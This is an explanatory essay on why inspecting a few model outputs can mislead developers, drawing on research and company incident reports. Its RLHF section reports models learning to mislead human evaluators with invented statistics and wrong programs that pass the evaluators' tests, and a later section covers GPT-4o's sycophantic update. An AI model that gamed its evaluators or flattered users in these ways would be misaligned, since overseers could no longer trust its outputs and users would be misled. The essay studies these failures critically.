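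These results weaken the case for a large bias in medical trials generally, but they are a less direct test of it. Trials with blinded assessors may differ from other trials in their patients, treatments and quality, and any of these differences could hide a real bias or create a false one. The four pooled studies also mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, which an assessor's hopes can do little to influence. Another review from 2023, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rated the evidence for exaggeration as moderately certain when it came from two assessors within one trial, but of low certainty when it came from comparing separate trials.

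The size of the bias also seems to depend on the field. In cancer research, teams have compared local investigators' assessments with those of central reviewers for the same patients. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* describes three earlier studies of how often tumours responded to treatment. One found that local investigators overestimated the benefit by 17.5%, while the other two found no evidence of overestimation.

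### From patients to pairs of answers

The medical result can be translated into a win rate if the reader marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and a version wins a pair when it passes and the other fails. Let the old version fail at rate $f_o$ and the new one at rate $f_n$, and suppose that on any given prompt they fail independently. Then

$$\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{losses}}=\frac{f_o(1-f_n)}{f_n(1-f_o)}=\frac{1}{R}$$

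where $R$ is the odds ratio for failure. The new version's win rate is therefore $1/(1+R)$. For two equally good versions $R$ is 1 and the win rate is 50%. If knowing the label shifts $R$ to 0.64, as in the average medical trial, a useless edit will appear to win 61% of pairs. The ends of the medical interval correspond to win rates of 51% and 70%.

Reading more pairs would make this worse. A test needs about 200 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, so a developer with the average bias who read that many would probably find a statistically significant improvement where none existed. With eight pairs, the same bias raises the chance that a useless edit wins at least six from 14% to about 34%.

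The figure for developers could be smaller, because an answer stays on the screen and the reader can check its facts, whereas a doctor judging how well a patient is functioning has to rely more on impression. A reader's hopes are also more likely to distort a judgment that the new version is better overall than a judgment that it is shorter, since they have little effect on a word count. In the 2012 review, the average ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although the trend wasn't statistically significant.

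The bias could also be larger than in a clinical trial. An assessor in a trial can't choose the patients or stop the trial when the new treatment is ahead, but a developer usually chooses the prompts and decides how many pairs to read. These choices add to any bias from the labels. Hiding the labels wouldn't remove the effect of these choices or stop polished but wrong answers from impressing the reader.

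None of the studies cited here randomised whether developers knew which output came from their own tuned model, so the 61% is an extrapolation from medicine. A team could measure its own bias by showing developers pairs of outputs, with correct labels on a random half of the pairs and swapped labels on the rest. Because the texts would be of the same quality in both halves, any difference in the tuned version's win rate beyond chance would come from the labels. If correct labels raised the win rate of an equally good version to 61%, swapped labels should lower it to 39%, and about 80 pairs in each half would be enough to detect the difference four times in five. Comparing correct labels with no labels would take about 320 pairs in each half, because the expected difference is half as large.

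### Which answer comes first

A developer who always reads the old answer first, or always puts the new one on the right, may favour one version without knowing it. The language model that Zhang and Fan used as a judge changed its verdict on as many as 21.5% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Some of those changes may have been random. But if they all came from a preference for the answer shown first, and the judge split the other pairs evenly, a version that was always shown first would beat an equally good one 61% of the time, which happens to match the estimated effect of knowing the label.

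Human readers may have a weaker preference for the first answer, or may prefer the second. When the new version always occupies the same place, the reader can't separate the effect of position from a real improvement, and adding pairs doesn't help. Varying the order helps because the preference then favours each version about equally often. With only eight pairs, tossing a coin for each one leaves a 29% chance that one version will come first in at least six. It is safer to put the new version first in exactly four pairs, chosen at random.

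## Tuned models that looked better than they measured

Hiding the labels and varying the order stop a reader from favouring a version because of who made it or where it appears on the screen, but not because it sounds confident or is neatly laid out. To detect when style has misled readers, researchers need to compare readers' judgments of a tuned model's outputs with scores against ground truth. Few studies have done this, and one of the best known has since been seriously criticised.

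### Learning to sound like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what this tuning achieved in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

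The outputs impressed the researchers at first. The models had often ignored instructions before tuning, but afterwards they stayed on task. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Three people judged each pair, shown in random order, and the majority decided. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. With 255 prompts, the 95% interval extends only about six points either way, so a small sample does not explain the result.

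The benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters scored 17 before the tuning and 10 after it. A larger one fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The tuned models also did no better than the untuned ones on tests of general knowledge and programming, and adding more of the same training data didn't help.

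To explain the gap, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the tuned models' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt to estimate how close a perfect imitation would come.

| Feature | LLaMA before tuning | After tuning on 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
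| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The tuned models had learned nearly all of ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues think this is because the tuning data was tiny compared with the data used to first train a model. It was enough to teach a format but not a large body of facts. In one example, a tuned model explained how two machine-learning algorithms differ. Like ChatGPT, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its explanation was completely wrong. A reader who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

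The study makes this explanation plausible but doesn't quite prove that the crowdworkers misjudged the answers. Nobody checked the 255 pairs for correctness. The prompts included requests for creative writing and ideas, where factual knowledge matters less, and the researchers removed programming questions because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably. Some of the tuned answers may really have been as good as ChatGPT's. "Equal or better" also counts ties in the tuned model's favour. If 40% of the pairs were ties, for example, the 70% figure would mean that the tuned model won 30% of the comparisons and lost 30%.

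The first impression was also partly right, since the tuned models did follow instructions better and produced less toxic text. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained on about 6,000 questions written to resemble Natural Questions, the two LLaMA models' scores rose to 22 and 27. These models are long obsolete, but the mistake would be easy to repeat. A developer who trains a support assistant on polished answers from a larger model will probably get polished answers, but those answers may state the refund policy incorrectly.

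### Judges who were wrong about the answers they read

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, closed the main gap in that evidence by having people judge the same outputs that the researchers scored for correctness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to tune a model. People rate a set of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Further training then teaches the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If confident writing sways raters, the reward model can learn the same preference, and the language model can learn to exploit it.

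The experiment covered two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tuned one version of this model with a reward model trained on ratings for this task, and another with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people checking such programs in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests.

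The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset and had people judge answers from before and after the tuning. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per answer. The ten programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had screened all the evaluators in a trial stage, dropping people who cheated, were careless or simply agreed with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and none saw the same question twice.

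| Training | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators who made more errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, Arena-based reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 90% |

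Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the rise in approval reflected almost no real improvement. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. Most evaluators became less accurate, including nine of the ten programmers, so the decline was not due to a few gullible people. However, with so few programmers, their result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

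Evaluators' comments help explain their errors. Before tuning, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which helped evaluators notice that it was wrong. After tuning, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One answer about academic publishing quoted made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, so feeling certain would not have protected a reader from error.

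After tuning, the model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator had written, while wrong programs from the earlier version usually failed the first test. In one case, the new program passed the evaluator's tests and the old one failed them, although the new one passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the old one passed 58.3%. The new programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to follow and relied more on their tests. Evaluators didn't put less effort into the new programs, on which they spent slightly longer (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

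People reading outputs can also miss a real improvement. In a further experiment on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. The models were correct more often, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model had learned to choose better answers but not to explain them well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer going by impressions would have kept the model that argued well and perhaps discarded the more accurate one.

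Wen and colleagues observe that developers can usually tell that a model has learned to game a metric by "spot-checking a few examples". They warn that this may fail when the training rewards whatever persuades people, because developers can be misled like anyone else.

The experiment doesn't test side-by-side inspection directly, because each evaluator judged one answer at a time. Seeing two answers that disagree might prompt a reader to check the passage, which could reduce the errors. But in most of the sample, the old and new versions were either both right or both wrong. When both give the same wrong answer, a comparison may only show which one has the better argument for it.

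### Bugs in the training

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious flaws in this work, which they had set out to build on. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later became part of the ICLR 2026 blog track. When they reran the code for the reading task, the model they trained gave the same letter, either always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. Before tuning, the model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

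A short reading can catch this fault. A model that gives one letter 98% of the time has an 85% chance of giving it eight times in a row, whereas a balanced model would give eight identical letters less than 1% of the time. But a reader who is judging how persuasive each argument is may not look at the letters.

The odd pattern led the team to inspect the code, where they found three problems:

- The language model rarely saw enough of the story during training. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. When the team had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question.
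- The reward models never saw the story. They received the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.
- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. This may have pushed the model towards dense code, which could partly explain why evaluators found its programs hard to read.

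If neither the model nor the judge that rewards it can see the passage, the model can only learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues therefore argue that the experiment didn't show what ordinary RLHF does, and that the reported effects are probably much too large.

They tested this by correcting the reading task with the Arena-based reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced the Llama 2 model with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Tuning now made the model much more accurate, the opposite of the original result. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% according to the main text, but from 36% to 70% according to an appendix, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

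The correction doesn't establish that the missing text caused the original effect, although Chandna and colleagues attribute it "entirely" to that in their summary. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but removed the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The change of model or the added reasoning may have been enough to remove it. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial, because they corrected only one of the three setups, lacked the computing power for further runs, and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead people, both in theory and in some real products.

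The original team replied that the limits were realistic, because many companies can't afford to train on long texts and human raters with little time can't check a long article either. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended. Their reply is partly convincing as a description of hurried rating, but the 2024 paper described the training as standard practice and didn't mention that the models could not see most of the passage, so readers could not have known how unusual the setup was.

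The criticism doesn't invalidate the human judgments. However the models came to be tuned that way, 45 screened and paid people read their outputs without knowing the source, and most became worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. This shows that tuning can raise approval without raising correctness, and that blinding doesn't prevent it. The study no longer supports any estimate of how often normal tuning has this effect. The bugs may even make the case more relevant to developers, since unnoticed bugs in training code are fairly common, and here they produced outputs that people liked better.

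### Steering: from striking samples to measurements

Activation steering became widely known through examples whose effect was obvious at a glance. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-2-XL, a small 2019 model, with "I hate you because". The unmodified model went on to call the person disgusting. The researchers then recorded the model's activations for the word "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", and added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing. This time it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

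They were unusually open about how they chose their examples. For each one, they generated three pairs of normal and steered outputs and printed the pair they found most compelling. They tried various word pairs to get good results, and left out one of twelve vectors because its three outputs were unimpressive. They also published failures. For instance, they spent an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one.

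Choosing the best of three outputs can make a method look much more reliable than it is. If a vector produces a striking output 40% of the time, at least one of three outputs will be striking 78% of the time, and if it does so 20% of the time, 49%. A developer who presses "regenerate" twice and shows a colleague the best reply creates the same impression, probably without keeping a record of the other two.

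Turner and colleagues also measured the effect of steering, and some of the measurements matched the samples. At the best setting, a vector for weddings made over 90% of outputs mention wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. The vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to factual questions. Other effects were smaller. In a later version of the paper, Llama 3 continued negative film reviews in a positive tone 67% of the time with steering and 42% of the time without it. Toxicity in the same model fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering also made the reviews less fluent by the paper's automatic measure, a flaw that is easy to forgive in a single amusing sample.

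Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs instead of averages. They tested 40 datasets on two chat models, each question offering one answer that showed a trait and one that didn't. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the first answer,

$$m=\operatorname{logit}(y_+)-\operatorname{logit}(y_-)$$

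where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before turning it into a probability. They added the steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means that the vector pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative one means that it pushes the wrong way.

In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Some of the variation was unrelated to the trait. For example, some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the data used to make the vectors. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked when the instructions changed, but less strongly on average.

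If 45% of inputs move the wrong way, eight randomly chosen questions would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A reader might still miss the effect, because a small shift in the logits may not change the visible answer. But where the effect is visible, a modest random sample would expose the problem that hand-picked demonstrations would hide.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that developers can sometimes predict whether a steering vector will be unreliable before reading any outputs. Steering works better when the activation differences for the individual examples used to build the vector point in similar directions, and when the activations for the trait and its opposite form clearly separate clusters. If the differences point in different directions, their average may not represent the trait well.

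A comparison of steered and unsteered outputs also leaves out a practical alternative, which is to ask the model for what one wants. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, includes that comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain that a language model marks each output from 0 to 2 for including the target concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The benchmark combines the three marks as

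$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

which counts as zero if any of them is zero. A passionate declaration of love in reply to a request for a recipe gets full marks for the concept and nothing overall. The original AxBench study found that prompting beat every steering method, and that steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. (A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, which researchers can then turn up or down.)

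Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut that result. They suspected that many of the features were mislabeled, so researchers were strengthening one concept and scoring the output for another. They matched features to topics using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several of the sites, steering then did about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. It still did worse than prompting, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model. Some of the improvement may come from choosing the steering strength separately for each feature, since the original study used one strength for all of them. To avoid rewarding lucky choices, they selected the strength on some outputs and scored it on others.

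Looking through the results, Jørgensen and Hansen found that the automatic scoring had given some outputs a zero for the target topic when they plainly contained it. In a small trial, Danish students gave some outputs higher marks than the language model had, though there was no clear evidence that either the students or the model favoured one method. The early demonstrations made steering look more dependable than it was, but the first benchmark scores probably understated what one form of it could do.

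### Forgetting Harry Potter

Unlearning is tuning meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books, which took about an hour on a single graphics chip. Asked who Harry Potter was, the tuned model described a British actor, writer and director. It also did about as well as before on common benchmarks, and it scored very low on the researchers' own test of how well its writing seemed to know the books.

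In 2024, Lynch and colleagues tested the same model in other ways. It still did well on the familiarity test, so the original samples were not flukes. But it answered questions on the books about as well as it had before unlearning. Other methods of questioning extracted more knowledge than a model ignorant of the books should have had, and its activations still represented that knowledge much as before. The unlearning had also unintentionally removed some knowledge of related subjects.

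The samples showed that the model had stopped writing about Harry Potter in the usual way. They couldn't show that it had forgotten him, because a model that knows something and doesn't mention it looks the same as one that doesn't know. A few direct factual questions might have overturned the impression that it had forgotten, which a thousand more open-ended prompts would have confirmed.

### When reading more makes the verdict worse

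A larger sample would have helped in only some of these cases, because they went wrong for different reasons. Reading more steered outputs, chosen at random, would have shown how often the vectors failed. Revealing the unlearned model's problem required a different kind of question, much as prompts outside the training subject can reveal the off-target effects of narrow fine-tuning. Neither remedy is enough for a reader who is swayed by style, because style biases each judgment they make.

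A larger sample only makes this error more convincing, as it does with the bias from knowing the labels. Suppose approval rises by 14.3 points, from about 43% to 57%, while correctness stays the same. The 14.3 points come from the programming task, but the two levels are assumed. A developer who judges eight programs from each version will approve more of the new ones 63% of the time, fewer 20% of the time, and equal numbers otherwise. With 100 programs from each version, the new version will get more approvals about 98% of the time.

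If customers find the old support assistant cold or hard to follow, a warmer and better organised answer is a real improvement, and reading outputs is a good way to notice it. But preferring an answer's style is not evidence that the answer is more accurate. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long, and the summary raters described in an earlier section also favoured length. Tuning often changes these features, so the bias favours whichever version sounds more persuasive.

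The agreement among evaluators suggests that a second reader will often share the bias. Using a language model as the judge may not help either, since GPT-4 rated Gudibande's imitation models much as the crowdworkers did. Catching the error requires checking answers against ground truth. On a factual question, checking eight answers this way can be more informative than judging several hundred by impression.

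## Released models: when informal impressions were wrong and when they were right

AI companies have occasionally published accounts of updates that went wrong. Readers can use these to compare people's impressions of a model with the test results and with what engineers eventually found. The accounts show that informal impressions can be right when formal tests are wrong, and vice versa. They can't show how often either happens, because a company has little reason to write about an update that its testers disliked but that turned out fine.

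### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

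Before the release, the results on OpenAI's fixed test sets generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Experts also spent significant time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls vibe checks, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these vague impressions against good test results, and it decided to release the model based on the results. By Sunday 27 April, the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

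Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the informal "vibe checks". OpenAI largely agrees, and has promised to block launches because of poor qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

The episode supports hands-on testing by experts but gives little support to side-by-side inspection. The A/B test partly measured which of two answers users preferred when they saw them together, so some of the evidence that misled OpenAI probably came from side-by-side comparison. A developer reading eight pairs could easily have preferred the same answers, since a little flattery is pleasant in a single answer. Even the experts, who had more time with the model and knew that OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, didn't identify the fault. Some were more concerned about the change in tone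 and style.

OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that were fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers report unease about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. The chance that an update they dislike is really faulty is then

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}\approx0.31$$

These rates are invented, but they show why a hunch can deserve attention and still be wrong most of the time. At 31%, it would make sense to delay the launch for a few days to work out what the testers had noticed.

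### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers shared examples of broken code and contradictory answers, and some speculated that Anthropic was throttling the model or had secretly changed it. Anthropic eventually traced the decline to three bugs in the software and servers that run its models. Nobody had tuned the models, but users can't easily tell bugs like these from a bad fine-tune.

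*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes the bugs:

- From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made this worse on 29 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
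- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens. The shortcut sometimes dropped the likeliest token altogether. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

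Vibe-testers often feel that benchmarks miss what they notice, and in this case they were right. Anthropic, quoted by Willison, says its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude breaks a program and then repairs it, a test that checks only the final program records a success, even though the user had to wait for the repair. The early routing error was also too rare to show up in an average. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a benchmark score would have dropped by less than a point, which is within the usual variation between runs.

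Other obstacles slowed the search. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load change. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

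If the routing error sent a person's first message to the wrong server, the next ones would probably go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. One programmer could get a run of bad answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong, and both would be reporting accurately. The Decoder concludes that the users were right, and as a group they were right that quality had fallen, although Anthropic denies the throttling that some of them suspected. Some complaints probably came from people who weren't affected by any of the bugs.

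Anthropic responded by promising more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. InfoQ quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised that the company seemed to have no unit tests for this code, meaning tests that check one small part of a program against a known result. His objection is reasonable for the third bug, because code that is supposed to find the most likely token has a correct answer, which can be checked without judging the model's prose.

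### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The 100-word limit described in an earlier section was one cause, but it went live only on 16 April. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March and found two earlier changes that had also made the product worse.

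On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had measured the loss in intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

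The other change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn, so Claude repeatedly lost the reasoning behind what it was doing. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

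InfoQ (2026) attributes the failure to catch all three problems to differences between the staff's setup and the public's. This explains the memory bug better than the change in reasoning effort, for which it is too simple because Anthropic had measured that change's drawback in advance. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. A developer comparing old and new answers in fresh sessions would never have triggered the memory bug, however many pairs they read, but might have found it the same day by returning to a session after a lunch break.

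### One developer and thousands of users

A large group of users can find faults that a single reader is unlikely to see. When the 2025 routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a developer who sent eight separate requests had about a 6% chance of encountering it. When the error peaked at 16% of requests, that chance was 75%. If 100,000 people had each sent ten requests at the early 0.8% rate, about 8,000 of those requests would have gone to the wrong server.

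A crowd also produces many false alarms. Suppose a model completes 60% of the tasks people give it and never changes. About 8% of new users will succeed with all of their first five tasks, and on average they will succeed with only three of the next five. The model will seem to them to have got worse. It should seem to improve for people who had an unlucky start, but many of them will have given up on it before then.

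The number of complaints therefore means little without a baseline. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 complained in a normal week, OpenAI would receive 5,000 complaints even if nothing were wrong with the model. A sudden rise, like the one on 29 August 2025, is more informative, though a popular post inviting complaints can also cause one. Anthropic says the first reports in March 2026 were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

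The type of complaint matters too. Thai characters in an English answer are strong evidence of a fault even if only one person sees them, because a working model almost never produces them. "It seems less intelligent" is weaker evidence, because people say it about working models all the time. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who went back to check on a reported fault wrote, "I cannot tell if the issue has been fixed". A developer with eight pairs of outputs will also have trouble detecting a small change in quality, but can act on one bizarre answer.

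### Reports of decline without a large cause

In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had deteriorated since its launch. Willison quotes Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who replied that the model file had not changed and that every server used the same file, software and temperature setting. This makes a real decline less likely, but Clinton gave no measurements of the outputs, and the 2025 bugs changed Claude's answers even though the model stayed the same. Rerunning a saved set of prompts and comparing the scores with those from launch would have been better evidence.

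OpenAI investigated similar complaints much more thoroughly. In autumn 2025, a growing number of users said that Codex, its programming agent, was performing worse. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of this in its own use or main product statistics, but it assigned a team to spend a week looking for causes. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. Evaluations of successive versions of the program and tests of two months of prompt changes showed no general loss of quality.

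The team did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and accuracy fell each time this happened within a session. This was happening in more sessions than before. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Users had also complained that tasks were taking longer, although OpenAI measured faster response times. In a few reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so those users may have been right about their own sessions even though Codex had become faster overall. People were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, which could make an unchanged model perform worse.

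OpenAI was investigating its own product and had an interest in finding nothing serious, but it published the faults it found, and its results are hard to reconcile with a large general decline. Those results don't make later complaints any less likely to be true. In May 2026, users said GPT-5.5 had got worse in Codex. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex announced the next day that his team had fixed two faults that could explain it, without saying what they were.

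### Blinded votes on GPT-4o and GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold and robotic, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back about a day later. Some complaints had a technical cause. In an announcement that Willison (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said the component that chooses which model answers had broken for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* offers the simpler explanation that users hate change. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had also deliberately cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, so some people who missed the old warmth had noticed a real change in manner.

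A blinded comparison can help show whether users dislike a new model's answers or just dislike being switched to it. An anonymous developer built a website where visitors read 5, 10 or 20 unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 and chose one from each pair. A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5.

This is weak evidence about users in general. VentureBeat mentions over 213,000 views but not the number of votes. People chose whether to visit the site and then whether to post their result, and a surprising result is more fun to post. If 45% of visitors preferred GPT-5 and they were one and a half times as likely to post, they would make up 55% of the posts. Individual results were also unreliable, because even after 20 rounds, a person with no preference would favour one model by at least 12 to 8 about half the time.

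The developer had told both models to give short, unformatted answers, because otherwise they were too easy to recognise. This improved the blinding, but it may have removed some of what people liked about GPT-4o. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, let the models write in their usual styles. It hired 490 evaluators, who held 850 conversations about personal advice, venting and other subjects where personality matters. The labels were hidden and randomised, but an evaluator who knew that GPT-4o often used emojis might have recognised it.

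Surge's evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Excluding ties, GPT-4o's win rate was about 53%, and a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the company's phrase "clear preference" is too strong. The 95% interval for that win rate is roughly 49% to 56%, so the study is evidence against the idea that most people would find GPT-5 much worse, at least on these topics.

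Users' more specific complaint, that GPT-5 sounded robotic, held up better. Blinded evaluators marked more than half of both models' answers as sounding robotic, but they marked GPT-4o's clearly less often, even though they were almost evenly divided about which model they preferred overall. They also found sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers, compared with 2% of GPT-5's.

Larger collections of public votes didn't settle the matter. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests* reports that GPT-5 came first for text and coding on LMArena. Scale AI, which runs a rival ranking based on users' preferences, was surprised that GPT-5 did worse there than its benchmark scores suggested. It also found a large gap between two models that OpenAI offered to developers, gpt-5 and gpt-5-chat. The website and Surge both tested gpt-5-chat, while ChatGPT switched between models depending on the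 question. People who disagreed about "GPT-5" had therefore not always read the same model's answers.

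## Studies of better ways to inspect a small number of outputs

Even companies with large testing budgets sometimes recommend starting with a few outputs. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes a product in which one Claude model directs several others as they search for information. Anthropic advises developers to start with about 20 representative queries, because early changes tend to have large effects. In its example, one prompt edit might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%.

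The arithmetic supports this advice. If the two versions succeed or fail independently on each query, the new one alone succeeds on 56% of queries and the old one alone on 6%. The two would then differ on about 12 of the 20 queries, and the new one would win 90% of those. An earlier section showed that a dozen decisive pairs are enough at that win rate.

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. According to the guide, small samples are enough while each change has a large, noticeable effect, but more mature agents may need larger and harder tests. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes about 900 queries, by the calculation above. Twenty queries will still usually produce a winner at that stage, so a developer may not notice that the test has become too small.

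Both guides offer advice from experience, and the rise from 30% to 80% is an illustration. A developer can't know the size of an effect beforehand, but can find out with little effort whether it is large by running 20 queries. A result of 16 successes against six shows that the effect is large, while 15 against 14 shows only that it is not.

Retesting on collected failures can make an unchanged assistant seem to improve, a drawback the guide doesn't mention. If an assistant gets any refund question wrong 30% of the time, at random, a developer who collects 20 failures and asks the same questions again without changing anything will see about 14 correct answers. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the developer has to rerun the old version alongside the new one.

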